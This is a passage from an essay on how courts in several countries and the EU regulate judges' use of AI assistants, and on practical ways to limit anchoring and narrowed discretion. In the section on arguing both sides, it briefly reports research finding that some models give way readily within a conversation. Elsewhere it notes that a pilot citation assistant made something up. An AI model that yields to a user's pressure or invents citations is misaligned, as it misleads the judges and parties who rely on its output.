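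The courts also give different grounds for keeping AI out of legal analysis. English judges were advised in October 2025 that public chatbots did not produce convincing analysis. This ground weakens as models improve, and GPT-5 already applied the law in the car accident case more consistently than the federal judges did. Quebec's courts hold that judging is a human act however sophisticated the software, so a better model gives them no reason to change the rule. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued in October 2026, moves toward Quebec's position. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, it prohibits AI from determining outcomes or displacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or exercise of discretion. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) quotes its requirement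 that the responsible judge review, verify and approve every AI output.

These rules do little to prevent discretion flattening, because a judge can verify the output and exercise her discretion while still considering only sentences close to the assistant's proposal.

India's draft is much more favourable to AI. It contains a presumption in favour of adoption, and a court that refuses a tool would have to record its reasons. Some of its bans are still stricter than American practice. Courts could not use AI to score how likely a defendant is to flee or reoffend, or to determine whether a witness is credible. Judges could use AI in reaching a decision, provided the result does not rest on AI alone and they make an "independent judicial evaluation" of any AI output on how to rule. The draft does not explain what makes an evaluation independent, so a judge who read a recommended sentence, thought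 about it for a minute and adopted it might well comply.

Pakistan's Supreme Court made a similar distinction in April 2025. According to Dawn's *AI platforms such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek can enhance judicial efficiency* (2025), Justice Syed Mansoor Ali Shah wrote that AI could help with research, drafting and decision support but must never replace judicial decision-making. The court recommended that judicial policy bodies consider detailed guidelines. Judges there were already using JudgeGPT, and the judge who asked it for the outcome of the two brothers' case could have described the answer as decision support.

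American federal judges work under interim guidance that the courts' administrative office circulated in July 2025. It permits them to use AI but warns against delegating core functions such as deciding cases. It also tells them to verify any AI output they use and leaves them to consider whether to disclose that use. A separate effort to write formal rules on AI in litigation has almost stopped. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* attributes this partly to concerns about the burden on litigators and difficulty defining AI.

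### Europe regulates the tool

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 mainly regulates AI systems and the organisations that make or use them, rather than how judges reason. It classes a system as high-risk if it is meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. The maker of such a system must manage its risks and build in automatic logs. The maker must also design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. An organisation that uses such a system must assign competent people to oversee it.

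Purely administrative software, such as a program that removes names from judgments, falls outside this category. A tool for judges can also be exempt if it does not materially influence decisions, for instance because it improves work that a person has already finished or only does preparatory work for an assessment. Software that checks a completed judgment would probably be exempt, so the Act would treat it as low-risk even though Quebec and New South Wales rule out this use. The exemption for preparatory work is more troubling, because a summary that a judge reads before she has a view may influence her more than any later check. The classification also depends on the maker's intended purpose, so a general chatbot that a judge consults on her own initiative may not count as high-risk.

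The duties for high-risk systems were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). For systems that the Act lists by their use, including those for courts, the duties now apply from December 2, 2027.

### Before the judge has decided

Most of these rules are about who decides, and few help a judge keep the tool from influencing her view while she is still forming it. The most practical help comes from an optional checklist at the end of Quebec's guidelines. In its seventh step, the judge confirms that she did her own analysis before consulting the tool, kept a record of it, and did not use generated text as the starting point for her reasons.

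Having the judge write down a tentative sentence before she sees the assistant's proposal is meant to limit anchoring. Suppose she writes "18 to 24 months", then opens a proposal of 30 and settles on 29. She can see from her note how far she has moved and ask whether the assistant told her anything that justified it. Without the note, she may come to believe she was always thinking of something near 30, much as Simon's students came to find the winning arguments stronger without noticing why.

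The evidence for having judges record their own view before seeing a computer's advice is indirect. People who had already predicted whether a defendant would reoffend seldom changed their minds after seeing such advice. The same reluctance could lead judges to ignore good advice as well as bad. A judge who dislikes a defendant would only be recording her dislike, and might then feel bound by it. It probably helps if she also notes her main reasons and how sure she is, so that she can test her view instead of defending a number. The method also takes time, which a Brazilian judge with more than eight rulings to make in a day may not have.

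Next, she might ask the assistant for the strongest case on each side. This would give her some of what a good pair of briefs would, and it could matter most when one party has a poor lawyer or none. She should ask for each case in a separate conversation. Suttle and Lillis found that some models give way much more readily within a conversation, so pressing a chatbot to reconsider may mostly show its tendency to agree. She should also be wary of asking which argument wins, because reversing the order of the arguments sometimes reversed the models' verdict.

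A model can create false balance by writing a fluent argument for a hopeless position, so two equally polished arguments don't show that the question is close. If a statute exempts the building with the leaking roof, for example, a moving argument for the tenant doesn't change the law, but it may tempt the judge to read the exemption too narrowly.

When the law leaves a real choice, a judge may do better to start by asking the assistant which outcomes the law allows. For example, a tenant might send her renewal notice a day late from a hospital bed. If the judge asks whether the lease has ended, the assistant will probably answer yes or no. If the judge instead asks which rulings a court could properly make and what authority supports each, the judge may learn that some courts excuse a short delay that harmed nobody, or do so only on conditions. The judge can then check each authority, which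 is much easier than checking whether the assistant weighed several factors correctly.

Asking a model to list the possible outcomes addresses discretion flattening more directly than the other methods do, but the model may list too few, since models tended to treat a standard as a rule when Patel and colleagues asked them for reasonable amounts. If a judge takes a list of three options as complete when there are five, the list narrows what she considers. She would do well to write her own list first. Posner and Saran asked GPT-5 only for a ruling, so its failure to mention that the South Dakota question was open does not show how it would have responded if asked for the possible outcomes.

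### Showing more than one answer

A judge can also learn something about the range from how much an assistant's answers vary, but a chat window hides this variation. Nielsen and colleagues argue that courts should use interfaces that help people notice a model's mistakes and recover from them. One design would show several responses side by side and highlight where they overlap. Another would mark the important passages in a document while keeping the full text. They also want an interface to archive outputs so that other people could repeat a judge's questions.

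Some arithmetic shows what side-by-side answers would add. Suppose a model answers "yes" to the trampoline question 80% of the time and "no" otherwise. A judge who asks once will usually see a confident "yes" and no sign of doubt. If she sees five independent answers, the chance that at least one is "no" is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

and with ten answers it is about 0.89. Disagreement among the answers is a useful warning. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because models can converge on a figure such as 24 hours' notice when the law sets none. The design also assumes that judges will read five answers, and those with the heaviest caseloads, who have most to gain from AI, have the least time to do so.

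The same team's experiment with highlighted complaints somewhat supports the second design, since the students read faster and their view of the merits did not measurably change. But the complaints were short, and highlights in a thousand-page file might lead a judge to skip the rest.

### After the draft

Using AI only to check a finished draft, as Birss does, avoids most of these problems and should preserve the chance that the judge discovers while drafting that an opinion "won't write". But by the time the draft is finished she is committed to the result, so she will probably accept suggestions about wording and resist any suggestion that she is wrong. Asking the AI for inconsistencies invites suggestions about wording. She might get more from asking for the losing side's best ground of appeal while she can still change the result.

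Before the joint guidelines, the Superior Court of Québec gave 22 volunteer judges nine similarly limited, specialised AI assistants for 98 days (*Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project*, 2026). The assistants could revise or translate text, look up provisions of particular codes and check citations, but the court did not authorise them to draft judgments or interpret the law. Just over half of the 893 sessions used the writing assistant. None of the 19 judges who answered the final survey reported that AI had influenced a judicial decision.

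That result offers limited reassurance, because judges' own reports are poor evidence of what influenced them. The judges who read the forged passport case would probably also have denied that the father's sick daughter influenced them. But these tools had little opportunity to influence anyone, since the judges who used them averaged about three sessions a week each, mostly on matters of language.

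Midway through the pilot, an update to the Microsoft platform changed how the assistants behaved, and the team had to test them all again. A court that approves a tool once, or relies only on the yearly audit in India's draft, could miss such a change for months. Testing also showed that the citation assistant had made something up, so even a tool that only checks a draft can add an error to it.

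### Disclosure and logs

When judges disclose their use of AI, the parties have a chance to respond to what the judge has read. The Victorian Law Reform Commission found that Colombia and the Vatican require disclosure, that California asks judges to consider it when AI creates content for the public, and that New Zealand and England do not require it. The Commission also lists Illinois among the places without a duty, but the sentence it quotes concerns pleadings, which the parties file. Draft guidelines from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, give the most practical detail. Under them, a judge who used AI-generated text in a ruling would put it in quotation marks and cite the chatbot.

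If every judgment ends with a line saying that the court used AI, the disclosure may become uninformative. The landlord with the leaking roof still wouldn't know whether a program corrected the judge's spelling or suggested that the landlord should lose. Judge Newsom's appendix, which includes his questions and the full answers, is far more useful because a lawyer can see how he framed the questions. It would be reasonable to require this much detail only when an answer concerned a disputed issue in the case. Quebec's courts go further and advise judges not to use AI to obtain outside information that could affect a decision unless the parties have had a chance to debate it.

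Judges in Victoria told the Commission that they worried about their privacy and reputation if their AI prompts became known. The concern has some basis, because a prompt can reveal a half-formed view the judge later abandoned, and courts keep drafts and deliberations private. Fear of public disapproval is a weaker reason for secrecy. In Fine's experiment, people rated judges who combined AI with their own expertise only slightly lower, though that tool advised on bail and sentencing and did not write opinions.

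Logs could help courts learn how judges use AI without publishing anything about a particular case. By analysing such records, researchers found that about a fifth of the JudgeGPT prompts in Pakistan delegated substantive work. Quebec's pilot kept each judge's conversations private from the court's leadership and from the ministry that hosted the system, which protected the judges' independence but left the court relying on what they reported. A court could protect that independence and still learn from the logs by letting independent researchers study them after names and case details are removed. But an official tool's logs don't record what a judge asks a chatbot on her own phone, or what she was thinking. If judges expected a disciplinary body to read the logs, more of them would probably use their own phones instead.

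### What happens when a judge breaks the rules

Victoria's Supreme Court told the Commission that it had no plans for guidelines for judges and expected to deal with many of the issues case by case. This can work for mistakes that come to light in a case. In 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors, and both later said that staff members had used AI. The lawyers could find these errors by comparing the rulings with the authorities and the record.

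An appeal is a good way to catch invented cases, misquoted evidence and plain errors of law, but a poor way to catch an AI assistant's influence on the judge. An appeals court sees the record and the opinion, not the order in which the judge read things or the proposal she started from. If she adopted a criminal sentence the assistant proposed and it falls within the permitted range, the opinion will look the same as if she had chosen it herself. As AI tools improve, they will invent fewer citations for lawyers to find, so appeals may reveal less about judges' use of AI.

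A litigant who suspects that a judge let AI make the whole decision can do little by suing the judge. American judges are generally immune from civil suits over their judicial acts, even mistaken or malicious ones, unless they had no jurisdiction at all. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* described *Phillips v. Parlade*, in which a man sued a Nevada state judge, alleging that she let AI make her ruling without any human judgment. Phillips argued that a ruling made entirely by AI was not a judge's act and fell outside her jurisdiction.

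Gloria Navarro, the federal judge who heard the case, rejected both arguments. Whether an act is judicial depends partly on whether judges normally do it and whether it concerned a case before the judge. Issuing a ruling in a pending case meets that test. Navarro did not decide whether the state judge had used AI or whether the law would have allowed it.

Phillips's argument resembles Meliniotis's view that a legitimate decision needs a human author, but as a rule about lawsuits it would have let any losing party sue the judge personally by alleging that a machine wrote the ruling. The judge might then have had to open her files to disprove the allegation. Immunity protects the judge and leaves the ruling open to appeal, where Phillips would also have had trouble proving his claim.

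India's draft offers a more direct remedy. A party harmed by a prohibited use of AI could complain to the court where it happened, which would make whatever order it thought fit. The court might therefore have to judge its own conduct. The party would also have to know that the judge had used AI, and in most cases would know only if the judge had disclosed it.
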